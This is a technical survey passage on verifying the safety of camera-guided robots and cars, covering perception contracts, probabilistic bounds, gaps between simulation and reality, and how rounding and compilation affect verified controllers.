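Harmless errors can also make a proof fail. A network's output often changes when an ordinary image is altered very slightly in a specially chosen way. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out that a whole robot can be less fragile than its network, because the physical world changes smoothly and an occasional wrong output need not matter.

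Small pixel changes are also a poor description of how real images change. If a camera turns by the width of one pixel, a pixel at the edge between a black tyre and a white wall can jump from 0 to 255, although the scene is almost the same. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) therefore replaces pixel bounds with geometric changes to the image. It constructs a mapping from the robot's state to the images the robot could see there, and a verification tool uses this mapping to compute which states can follow. The guarantee covers only images that the mapping can produce, which excludes a reflection in a puddle unless someone has modelled it.

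A neural network can also serve as the image model. Hsieh and colleagues describe a study by Sydney Katz and others that used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images resembling a given set. This produced a smaller network that computes the estimated position directly from the robot's state, so a verifier doesn't have to handle images. The proof holds for the real camera only if the generator imitates it well enough in every state. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues consider it an open question whether such generators are valid substitutes for the real environment.

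### Perception contracts

Another approach avoids images and asks how wrong the module's output can be before the robot becomes unsafe. Let x be the robot's state, e the environment (such as light and weather), and h(x, e) the output of the camera and network together. The control program g turns this output into a command, and f gives the state one control cycle later:

next state = f(x, g(h(x, e)))

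A perception contract is a map M that gives, for each state x, a set M(x) of permitted outputs. Take a set R of safe states and a set E of environments. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every x in R and every e in E.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R for every x in R and every y in M(x).

Together, conformance and correctness make the robot safe. If it starts in R, conformance ensures that the module's output is in M(x), and correctness then ensures that the next state is in R. The same argument applies to every later cycle, so the robot is in R at every step. These models advance in discrete steps, so unlike a dL proof, they don't cover the time between decisions.

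Ordinary verification tools can prove correctness because it does not involve the network. Researchers check conformance, which does involve the network, on samples. Widening M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

The argument can look circular, because the contract has to hold in every state the robot reaches, and which states it reaches depends on how well it perceives. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this objection for a version of the proof that uses reachable states instead of an invariant. The paper's answer is that one can start with a very rough set of states that is certainly large enough. One can also check the set afterwards. If it contains every state the robot could reach with outputs from M, the real robot cannot leave it, because all its outputs up to the moment of leaving would have been in M. But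 if the set is rough, the network has to conform even in states the robot never visits.

### The corridor robot with a camera

Suppose the corridor robot measures distance with a camera and a network whose error grows with distance. At a true distance of d centimetres, the contract permits any reading d̂ with

0.9d − 1 ≤ d̂ ≤ 1.1d + 1

The robot needs 5.5 cm of free space to drive for a full cycle. If d is less than 5.5 cm, the reading d̂ is less than 1.1 × 5.5 + 1 = 7.05 cm. A control program that drives only when d̂ ≥ 7.05 cm therefore never drives with less than 5.5 cm of space, and the rest of the corridor proof works as before. The robot sometimes stops early, but never more than about 9 cm from the obstacle.

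With a single error bound for all distances, the robot would stop much earlier. In a 10 m corridor the error can reach 101 cm, so the threshold would be 106.5 cm and the robot would stop roughly a metre from the obstacle.

The proof requires only a small part of the contract, namely that the network never reports 7.05 cm or more when the true distance is below 5.5 cm. With 5.5 cm or more of free space, driving for one cycle is safe whatever the camera reports. If a developer tests the network at distances spread evenly over the 10 m, only 0.55% of the tests check this requirement, so the network could conform in the other 99.45% and the robot could still drive into every obstacle.

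### Lane keeping

Hsieh and colleagues applied this approach to a simulated electric car. A network called LaneNet estimates how far the car is from the centre of its lane and at what angle it is driving. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells, for example 30 cm by 3 degrees, and built the contract for each cell as follows:

1. Generate at least 300 images with known positions and headings, and fit a linear formula for the network's typical output. This takes account of any constant bias.
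2. Let an optimizer find the output closest to the typical one that would make the car violate the invariant in the next step.
3. Permit every output that is closer to the typical one than that.

This makes the contract correct by construction. A tool that checks C programs also confirmed the invariant for the control program's code. Hsieh and colleagues then measured what share of LaneNet's outputs conformed to the contract. In the finest of three divisions, several cells exceeded 90%. Conformance was higher when the test images showed only two-lane roads than when they also included four- and six-lane roads.

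In one band of cells, the permitted set shrank to almost nothing. The invariant required that the car's tracking error, which combines its distance from the centre with its angle, never increase. The band includes cars that are exactly on course and cars that are off-centre but heading back at just the right angle. In both cases the error is zero, so the slightest misreading increases it.

The car is in little danger near the centre of the lane, so Hsieh and colleagues consider the gap there unimportant. But the induction needs both conditions to hold in every cell the car visits, and a good control program steers the car towards the centre. An invariant that allowed small errors to grow up to a fixed limit might close the gap. The same pattern appeared for a farm robot that drives between rows of plants, so it does not seem to be peculiar to LaneNet.

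### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues studied a system that lands an aircraft by camera, running the real perception code in a simulated flight. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m. A network finds certain points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The environment is described by two numbers, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

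Their algorithm fits a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of the module's outputs on sampled images. It then computes every state the aircraft could reach if the module returned anything the contract permits. If some of these states lie outside the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller sets, removes environments in which the module was inaccurate, and repeats the process.

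For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a contract after 12 rounds. It had removed many environments with very dim or very bright light, and also some with nearly normal ambient light, because glare from the sun kept the network from finding the runway points. The module worked well at the same sun angles in dimmer ambient light. A tester who varied one factor at a time could easily have missed that these failures depended on both sun angle and ambient light.

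All 30 simulated landings in the remaining environments were safe, while 8 of 10 in the removed environments were unsafe. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm found no contract. It returned a group of starting positions and environments as a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from this group failed.

#### How much the 92.4% proves

The contract contained 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled outputs. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how far this could be from the true share. If p̂ is the measured share and n the number of samples, the true share is at least

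p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.001, this gives about 91.5%. Strictly speaking, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before the sampling, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many samples, the difference is probably small.

The safety theorem, however, requires every output to conform. In the 30 safe landings, 29,590 of roughly 30,000 outputs conformed, so the theorem's condition failed about 14 times per landing on average. One of the 30 flights also left the set of states the algorithm had computed as reachable. The theorem therefore does not explain why the landings were safe. The safe landings alone are fairly weak evidence, since a system that failed one landing in ten would still complete 30 in a row about 4% of the time.

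Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for a racing drone that flies through a sequence of gates in varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive that they aimed for only 70% conformance and measured 72.4%. Even so, all 20 simulated flights in the retained environments were safe, and 19 of 20 in the other environments were unsafe. In both studies, the algorithm was good at finding the environments in which the system fails, but the contracts were too incomplete to prove that the system succeeds in the rest.

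### From the reading back to the true value

A perception contract gives the possible outputs for a known state, but a running robot has only the output. An inverse perception contract takes the output and returns a set that should contain the true value. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tested this on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. Most of the error arose because the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter were not synchronized.

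A small network trained on 5,000 measurements returns an ellipsoid around the landing pad's likely position. If the ellipsoid fits in a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise, it moves to a point on the ellipsoid's surface and measures again. The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials with this method, but failed in 9 of 10 when it treated every reading as almost exact.

Sun and colleagues then changed the camera's buffer size, which determines how far the images lag behind. The pad was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements at the buffer size they had used for training, and in 11.05% at the largest size. Changing a software setting had made the contract unreliable, even though the room, the pad and the camera were the same. The 0.19% is a little puzzling, because a test had about 300 measurements, and a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%.

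#### Correcting a car's perception

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses inverse contracts to correct the perception of a simulated car, which must stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. For each reading, a network returns a set of states the car might be in, and the control program acts as if the riskiest were the true one.

The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three control programs. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with its ordinary perception networks it hit the other car or left its lane in all 45 scenarios without clear weather. Miao and colleagues had chosen severe conditions for those five kinds of weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe, or 73%, and lengthened the drive by only 2.8% on average.

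In the other 12 scenarios, according to the logs, the true state was at times outside the set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. All 12 failures occurred with two of the control programs. With the third, the correction worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios. The accuracy a perception module needs therefore depends on the control program that uses it.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car is safe if the set always contains the true state. The proof also assumes that a command that is safe in a riskier state is safe in every less risky one. This assumption is plausible for braking, since braking that prevents a collision from 10 m away also prevents one from 20 m. It is not true of steering. If the car could be anywhere from 50 cm left of the lane's centre to 60 cm right of it, the riskiest position is 60 cm to the right, so the program steers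 left. If the car is actually 50 cm to the left, steering left moves it closer to the edge of the lane. For steering, the theorem therefore needs the stronger condition that no two possible positions require opposite corrections.

### Guarantees with a probability

No measured contract reaches 100%, so some researchers allow for failures in the guarantee. Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that extends the rule of taking the largest error in n runs. They record the largest perception error in each of N runs and sort these values from smallest to largest. For a 95% bound, they take the value at position 0.95(N + 1), rounded up. With 1,500 runs, this is the 1,426th value. The error stays within this bound throughout a new run with a probability of at least 95%.

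However, the new run must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that all orders of the runs are equally likely. Independent runs under unchanged conditions are exchangeable.

Geng and colleagues also noticed that perception errors depend strongly on where the robot is. They divide the states into regions, compute a bound for each, and share the permitted 5% among the regions. They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the computed sets of reachable positions were about 21% smaller in total than with the best bounds that varied only with time, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. The network had not seen blurred images in training, but the runs used to set the bounds and the runs used to test them both had blurred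 images. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens if conditions change after the bounds are set.

#### Detection rates

A confusion matrix is the natural summary of a detector that reports classes such as "pedestrian". It is a table of how often the detector reports each class for each true class. *Pacti* (2023) describes an analysis that feeds a detector's true-positive rates into a model of a car's control program and calculates the probability that the car meets a safety requirement. Developers can also derive a contract for the detector from the requirement and the control program. Such a calculation can be far too optimistic if it treats successive images as independent, because a detector that misses an object in one image tends to miss it in the next.

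#### Checking the guarantee in a new environment

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine a probability of safety with a test of whether that probability still applies in another environment. They divide the states into tiles and count how often the module returns each estimate in each tile. Because the data are limited, they turn each frequency into a range of probabilities. A program then finds the lowest probability of success compatible with all the ranges. The result is a confidence of, say, 95%, based on the data, that a run succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − β.

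For a new environment, new data are used to work out which probabilities are plausible there, and then how likely these are to fall within the old ranges.

In the main experiment by Peper and colleagues, a simulated robot had to reach a target whose position it measured with artificial noise. The guaranteed probability of success was between 69% and 84%, depending on the starting point. Four new data sets from the same environment gave a validation confidence between 0.65 and 0.78. When they shifted all the measurements in one direction, the confidence was 0.00 in all ten cases, and the robot's actual success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out smaller shifts, which they could not clearly classify, so the experiment shows only that the method detects large changes.

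Another test, on Mountain Car with a camera, gave a guaranteed success probability of 99.91% for starting points such as one where the car is only a few steps from the goal and already moving towards it at top speed.

The validation confidence is the median over all tiles, so the module could behave quite differently from the model in almost half of them without lowering it. The model also draws a new environment at every step, as if fog could appear and vanish between two images, whereas the errors caused by real fog would persist.

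*CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate contract for each situation a component can be in. A perception module's guarantee could then serve as evidence for the assumptions of the component that uses its output. The evaluation so far covers only individual components.

### What the guarantees depend on

| Method | What the proof establishes | What has to be true of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | The network's answer does not change near a given image | The camera delivers images close to ones that someone has checked |
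| Image model, as in Estornell and colleagues | The robot stays within the computed states | The model can produce every image the camera can deliver in each state |
| Perception contract, as in Li and colleagues | The robot is safe for all permitted outputs | Every output conforms, although the evidence comes from samples, and the environment is one of those in E |
| Inverse contract, as in Sun and colleagues | The quadcopter lands in the right place if the pad is inside the ellipsoid | New measurements come from the same distribution as the training data |
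| Conformal bound, as in Geng and colleagues | At least 95% of runs stay within the computed states | New runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones |
| Probability ranges, as in Peper and colleagues | A run succeeds with at least a given probability | The ranges contain the true probabilities, and errors do not persist beyond what the model allows |

None of these methods proves that a network is accurate enough in the real world. A contract proof establishes how accurate the network has to be, and tests then provide evidence that it is.

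Defenders of contracts can reply that every camera-guided robot relies on such a condition, written or not, and that writing it down lets testers check it. Miao and colleagues similarly note that specifications let software engineers test components separately, and that perception networks normally have none. The landing study supports this, since searching for a contract revealed the glare problem before any aircraft flew.

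The reply is convincing when someone can check the condition before using the robot. An airport can measure the ambient light and the angle of the sun and switch the landing system off when they are outside the permitted range. "New runs come from the same distribution as the test runs" is also a clear condition, but no instrument measures it directly. Even a range of environments covers only the factors that someone thought to include. Li and colleagues' two numbers for light, for example, would not change if the lens were dirty. A designer can also leave the network unverified and add a simpler safety layer that can be verified, as in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). That layer also needs sensors, though, and its proof has to make assumptions about them.

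## Does success in simulation show that the assumptions hold?

Developers test robots in simulators because a simulated crash damages nothing and a computer can run thousands of trials overnight. Most of the tests of perception contracts, for example, used simulated aircraft and cars. But a simulator is also a model of the robot. It has its own equations for contact and friction, simulated sensors and timing, any of which can be wrong.

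### The model, the simulator and the robot

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a robot's behaviour in a simulator and its behaviour in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) stresses that this gap has many separate causes. A simulator can therefore reproduce a robot's motors accurately and still get the lighting wrong. A safety proof relies on another model, which can differ from both the simulator and the robot.

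The proof's model and the simulator may agree because they share a mistake. Suppose a developer enters a braking rate of 1 m/s² in both. The simulated robot from the stopping-distance example then always stops within 0.61 m, as the theorem predicts. If the real braking rate is only 0.5 m/s², the real robot hits the obstacle. Another 10,000 simulated runs would not reveal the problem, because they would all use the wrong braking rate.

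### Two neural networks that passed their tests

The model and the simulator can also differ. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) call this a model-to-simulation gap in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They studied neural networks that learn to drive on a highway in the traffic simulator highway-env.

Their dL model has two cars in one lane. The network controls the rear car, which makes a new decision at least every T seconds and can always brake at a rate of at least b. The front car can change its acceleration at any moment and brake at up to B, which may be greater than b. The main condition for safety is that the rear car would still stop behind the front car if both braked now:

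x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B)

Here x and v are the position and speed of the rear car, y and w are those of the front car, and L is the length of a car. With b = 5 m/s² and B = 6 m/s², two cars driving at 30 m/s need a gap of more than 15 m, because the front car can stop in 75 m and the rear car needs 90 m to stop. If the rear car does not brake immediately, it needs more room, which the model calculates as it does for the ground robot.

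The KeYmaera X proof shows that the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts. It holds for all values of the constants, and the reaction time and braking power can vary within their limits during the trip. A separate theorem covers a controlled car that drives in front.

The network chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues derived a condition on this choice from the proof, and a verification tool searched for every state in which a network's choice violates that condition. The proof follows the written specification of the case study, but the simulator differed from that specification in several ways.

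| | Specification and proof | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The command "brake" | Slows the car unless it has already stopped | Lowers a target speed by 5 m/s |
| Braking power | Varies between a minimum and a maximum | Always the maximum |
| Front car | Can brake hard at any time | Very rarely brakes hard |
| Speed | Between zero and the speed limit | Occasionally outside this range |
| Motion | Continuous | Calculated in small time steps |

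If a car is driving at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s, the simulator's "brake" command lowers the target to 15 m/s, and the car accelerates because it is still below the target. Prebet and colleagues therefore switched the simulator to commands that set the acceleration directly, and trained a new network.

This network drove flawlessly in the simulator's normal traffic, but the tool found 14,917 regions of states in which its choice was unsafe. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and another 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. In a separate test, the front car braked hard and the network's car had its brakes at minimum power. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all started from states in which a crash was avoidable. It had rarely encountered a hard-braking car in training,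 and had learned to rely on full braking power.

To train a second network, Prebet and colleagues gave cars a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. They also started most training runs in states from which a crash was avoidable, and assumed that the brakes always work at full power. This network had no crashes in 1,000 tests with a hard-braking front car. The tool still found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. These totals do not show that the second network was worse than the first, because its check also covered traffic with up to five cars. They are also not crash rates, because the simulations started where the tool had already found an unsafe choice.

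#### Crashes that the proof rules out

The car crashed despite making an emergency stop in 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 cases with hard braking, which the proof rules out. The cause was Euler's method, which the simulator uses to calculate motion in steps. In the simplest form of this method, the simulator moves the car at its current speed for one step and only then reduces the speed, so a braking car travels slightly too far. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop, but this method gives 41 m with 10 steps per second and 40.1 m with 100.

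With smaller steps these crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained. An error in the other direction would be more dangerous. A simulator that reduces the speed before it moves the car gives a stopping distance of 39 m with 10 steps per second, which could hide a real collision.

Prebet and colleagues assumed throughout that their model was right and the simulator was wrong, though they acknowledge that this assumption is not always justified. The written specification supported the assumption in this case. But the study did not involve a real car, so it cannot show whether the model or the simulator is closer to a real car.

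### How well simulation predicts success on real robots

Other researchers have compared simulators with real robots directly. Most of them study robot arms controlled by a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the box" into movements. They run several policies both in simulation and on real robots, then calculate the correlation r between the simulated and real success rates. An r of 1 means the rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

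*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns short videos of real rooms into simulated ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated results with data from RoboArena, which evaluates policies on real robot arms. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) adds cluttered scenes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests three existing simulators against the same real tasks.

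| Study | Tasks | Real trials | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Six tasks in reconstructed scenes | 20 per policy and task | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects | 752 | 0.96 |
| *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* | Picking up objects in clutter | 295 | 0.79 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | Nine tabletop tasks | 1,115 | 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the simulator |

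*RoboWorld* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.989 across eight policies, using a neural network as the simulator.

The correlation depends heavily on the task and the conditions. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 when it included three precision tasks. One of the three simulators in *A Practical Recipe* reached 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions, but only 0.24 when they changed the lighting and image quality. Chance also affects the correlation when there are few tasks. *FabricBench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.94 across six tasks, with 50 simulated and 20 real trials of each, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.99.

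Success rates in simulation and in reality can correlate perfectly and still differ. If three policies succeed in 70, 80 and 90% of simulated trials and in 30, 40 and 50% of real ones, the correlation r is exactly 1. Hickok (2026) found in *SO-101 Bench* that five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on a real robot arm, but the simulator overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points.

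The difference can be much larger for policies trained in a simulator, because they may learn to exploit its errors. *R2S-EGO* (2026) compares humanoid robot policies trained in two scenes that were reconstructed differently. Policies from one scene succeeded in 87.2% of simulated trials but only 10.0% of real ones, while policies from the other succeeded in 97.6% of simulated trials and 82.5% of real ones. The simulated results gave little indication that the first group would fail in most real trials.

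### Why average success says little about collisions

Most failures of a robot arm are harmless, such as failing to grasp a cup. A simulator can predict how often these failures occur and still be wrong about collisions. If a policy hits someone in one of every 1,000 trials, there is a 98% chance that 20 real trials will include no such collision. The success rate would hardly change if the policy hit people ten times as often.

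Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, measured safety violations, such as dropping an object or knocking one over, separately from task success. They tested three policies in 12 combinations of policy, task and conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 real trials of each combination. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The simulator did reproduce one kind of accident, since one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the real robot, but it did not predict how often violations would happen.

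Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, because 30 trials give only a rough estimate of a violation rate. The real scenes also only approximately matched the simulated ones. But the success rates came from the same trials and agreed well, so a good correlation on success is weak evidence that a simulator predicts accidents.

### What failure-free trials show

If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% for p = 3/n, and lower for higher failure rates. So n failure-free trials support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n.

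If a robot completes 20 trials without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate is about 15% per trial. After 1,000 collision-free trials, the limit is 0.3%. It takes 300,000 collision-free trials to support a rate below one in 100,000. A simulator can run that many quickly, but the limit then applies only to the simulated robot.

Simulation results also apply only to the conditions sampled. The second highway network had no crashes in 1,000 tests, which supports a crash rate below 0.3% when starting states are chosen the same way and the front car brakes hard. This is compatible with the 8,713 crashes that started from the tool's counterexamples, because random tests may seldom start in such states.

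The limit can fail when a danger is more common on the road than in simulation. Suppose a network crashes whenever the front car brakes hard, which happens in one of every 10,000 simulated trips. The network has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and its crash rate in simulation, 0.01%, is within the 0.3% limit. On a road where one trip in 100 involves hard braking, the same network crashes in 1% of trips.

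#### Correcting a simulated average

A few real trials can correct a simulator's average score. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) test a policy on the same objects and starting positions both in simulation and on a real robot, then add the average difference between the real and simulated scores to the average from many further simulations. If a policy averages 0.80 in the further simulations and its real scores are 0.15 lower on average than the matching simulated ones, the estimate is 0.65.

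With 60 paired comparisons, this reduced the number of real trials needed for a confidence interval of the same width by 20 to 25%. Adding more simulations can narrow the interval only so far, because the correction still comes from 60 real results. When the researchers used only easy starting positions, the correlation between paired results for one policy fell to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. Rare collisions are a problem for this method too, because if none of the real trials contains a collision, the average difference cannot show that the simulator misses them.

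### Randomizing the simulator

Developers often vary a simulator's friction, masses, delays or lighting from run to run to see whether a robot's success depends on one exact value. In the shared-mistake example, varying the braking rate between 0.5 and 1 m/s² would quickly produce a collision. Random emergency stops during training also helped the second highway network.

Random simulation runs can easily miss rare combinations. If a robot crashes only when ten independent parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, a random run has a one in 10 billion chance of producing the crash. A dL proof with symbolic limits covers every combination of those parameters, including this one, provided the model includes them.

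Randomization also cannot vary what the simulator leaves out. A simulator that treats a half-full tank as a solid block can change the block's weight in every run, but the liquid will never slosh. The simulation-gap functions described earlier have the same limitation, since they measure how much simple equations differ from a simulator.

Even when the simulator includes a quantity, someone has to think of varying it. For most of the training episodes in *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok randomized the lighting, cameras, background and robot colour, none of which affects how heavy an object is. In one task, the robot fails if it moves a bin by more than half an inch. If the simulated bin were much heavier than the real one, the robot could bump into it in simulation without failing, and varying the lighting would not reveal the problem.

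### Finding failures cheaply

Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) measured how well it does each, using a small rover that a neural network steers by camera. The researchers used a search program to look for small patches of image noise that would disturb the steering, then tested 60 of the resulting patterns on the real rover and compared each result with two simulated runs.

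The simulated rover left its track in 61 of the 120 comparisons, and the real rover also did so in 58 of those. In the other 59, the simulated rover stayed on its track, but the real one left it in 28. The real track had tighter turns, which may explain some of the failures that the simulator missed. Searching only on the real rover would have been impractical, because people would have had to reset it and watch its battery. With the simulator, they had a list of likely failures to try first on the real rover.

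Simulation can also expose mistakes in a proof's model. The simulator turned out to have caused the highway crashes that contradicted the proof. If the proof's model had been wrong instead, for example because its braking distance was too short, a simulated crash could have revealed the mistake before anyone tried the controller in a real car.

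## What can go wrong between the verified model and the running program?

Even if the equations describe the robot's motion well and every sensor reading is accurate, the theorem is about a hybrid program, which no computer can run. The robot runs machine code, which uses numbers with limited digits, takes time to compute, and shares the computer with drivers and other programs. The trusted base consists of the parts that the proof doesn't check but that must work correctly for the theorem to apply. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces this idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security.

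### Real numbers become machine numbers

In the corridor model, the test d ≥ εV compares exact real numbers. Suppose a programmer stores distances in whole centimetres, speeds in centimetres per second and times in milliseconds. The program computes the threshold εV as 25 × 220 / 1,000, and integer division drops the fraction, giving 5 instead of 5.5. A robot 5 cm from an obstacle then passes a test it should fail and can drive 5.5 cm before its next decision, which is enough to hit the obstacle.

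Smaller units remove this error but can cause a worse one. With speeds in millimetres per second and times in milliseconds, the threshold is exactly 55,000 micrometres. A signed 16-bit integer can hold at most 32,767, so on many processors the product wraps around to −10,536. The test then passes at every distance, even when the robot is touching the obstacle.

Floating-point numbers have a much larger range, but the gaps between them grow with their size. If a program stores positions as 32-bit floating-point numbers, measured in metres from a map origin 500 km away, neighbouring values are about 3 cm apart, which is more than half of the 5.5 cm threshold.

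Bohrer and colleagues deal with rounding by storing each quantity as an interval between two 32-bit integers. Their program does the arithmetic with 64 bits and replaces any result that doesn't fit into 32 bits with plus or minus infinity. A comparison can have three results:

- True, if it holds for all values in the intervals.
- False, if it holds for none of them.
- Unknown, if the intervals overlap so that it could go either way.

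In the example with whole centimetres, the threshold would be the interval from 5 to 6. At a distance of 5 cm the result is "unknown", which the program treats as "false", so it stops the robot. At 6 cm the result is "true". The robot may stop slightly too early, but rounding can't make it drive when it should stop.

*HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) uses floating-point numbers instead and proves a limit on the rounding error. Its example, a safety test for the dynamic window algorithm, compares the distance to an obstacle with a formula for the distance the robot needs. For speeds up to 20 m/s and coordinates within 5 km of the origin, the rounding errors on the two sides of the comparison add up to at most 1.11 × 10⁻¹² metres, about a hundredth of the width of an atom. The compiled test passes only if the obstacle is farther away than required by more than this amount, so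 it may fail when the exact test would pass, but it never passes when the exact test would fail. The limit applies only within these ranges, so a map with a more distant origin would need a new calculation.

Rounding can also be part of the safety theorem. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2025) combines dL with a logic for Java programs. In its case study, a Java program controls a car approaching a stop sign. The program uses integers, so it receives the car's distance and speed rounded to the nearest hundredth. The theorem is that the car never passes the sign, however many control cycles run.

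No theorem of this kind links the SAMS project's C code to the hybrid model of the dynamic window algorithm. Teuber and colleagues proved in Isabelle that their rules for combining the two logics are sound, but they have not yet built a practical tool for such proofs. Their theorem is about Java source code, so the software that compiles and runs that code remains in the trusted base.

### A permissive model becomes one program

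A real program has to pick one of the speeds that the corridor model permits. The theorem covers all of these speeds, so checking that each command stays within the model's limits is enough.

A model can also permit too little. If someone deleted the "stop" branch from the corridor model, the only remaining branch would fail its opening test once the robot was closer than 5.5 cm, so no run could continue. The theorem would still be true, but the real robot would still be moving, and its program would have to send some command the theorem doesn't cover. Bohrer and colleagues therefore also require a proof that the model permits the fallback, in this case stopping, whenever the invariant holds.

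*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes similar mistakes in the specifications of verified C code. Some of the mistakes had gone unnoticed for years. In a simplified version of one, a check applied only if a number was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. No number can be both, so the verifier never had to prove anything about the check. In another, a condition tested a buffer's length instead of its capacity.

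### The VeriPhy pipeline

VeriPhy, the chain of tools by Bohrer and colleagues, connects a dL proof to machine code through a series of further proofs.

| Step | Result | What the proof establishes | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prove the model | A dL theorem with an invariant | Every run of the model is safe | KeYmaera X |
| 2. Generate a sandbox program | A hybrid program that checks commands and measured motion | Every run of the sandbox is safe | KeYmaera X |
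| 3. Switch to intervals | The same program with machine integers | Whatever is true for the intervals is true for the real numbers inside them | Isabelle/HOL |
| 4. Write the program in CakeML | Source code with a definite order of steps | The code does only what the sandbox permits | HOL4 |
| 5. Compile | Machine code for ARM or x64 processors | The machine code behaves like the source code | HOL4 |

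The sandbox program surrounds an ordinary, unverified controller. In each cycle, it gets a command from the controller and checks it with a formula that KeYmaera X derives from the model. If the command fails the check, the sandbox sends the fallback command instead. It then reads the sensors and checks whether the robot moved as the model allows.

CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler. The CakeML program can't read a sensor or drive a motor directly, so it calls six external functions. They supply the constants, read the sensors, get a command from the unverified controller, send commands to the motors, determine when the loop ends, and handle violations.

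#### The end-to-end theorem

The final theorem combines all five steps. It assumes that:

- KeYmaera X has proved the model safe.
- The external functions behave as specified.
- The initial condition holds, and the measured motion passes its check in every cycle.
- The program doesn't run out of memory.
- The loop eventually ends because the stop function ends it.

Under these assumptions, the final state of the computer corresponds to a state of the real quantities in which the postcondition is true. For the corridor robot, this means d ≥ 0. Since the stop function may end the loop after any cycle, the result holds for runs of any number of cycles.

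The theorem allows the program to exit with an error if it runs out of memory. If the motors then keep turning at the last commanded speed, the robot will keep driving with nothing to stop it. A developer therefore needs a device outside the program, such as a timer that cuts power to the motors when commands stop arriving.

The theorem also assumes that each sensor value is exact. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could in principle represent sensor errors, but their proof about the CakeML program uses intervals that contain a single number.

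#### What remains trusted

Bohrer and colleagues list the parts of VeriPhy that a user still has to trust:

- The cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines of code, and the translation of definitions from one to the other, which they did partly by hand.
- The parser that reads the exported KeYmaera X proof. It is simple, and the proof checker prints the theorem so that a person can compare it with the original.
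- The solvers that decide statements about real arithmetic.
- Memory isolation, which means that the unverified controller can't change the sandbox's data.

The external functions for sensing and actuation belong on this list too, because the theorem assumes that they are correct.

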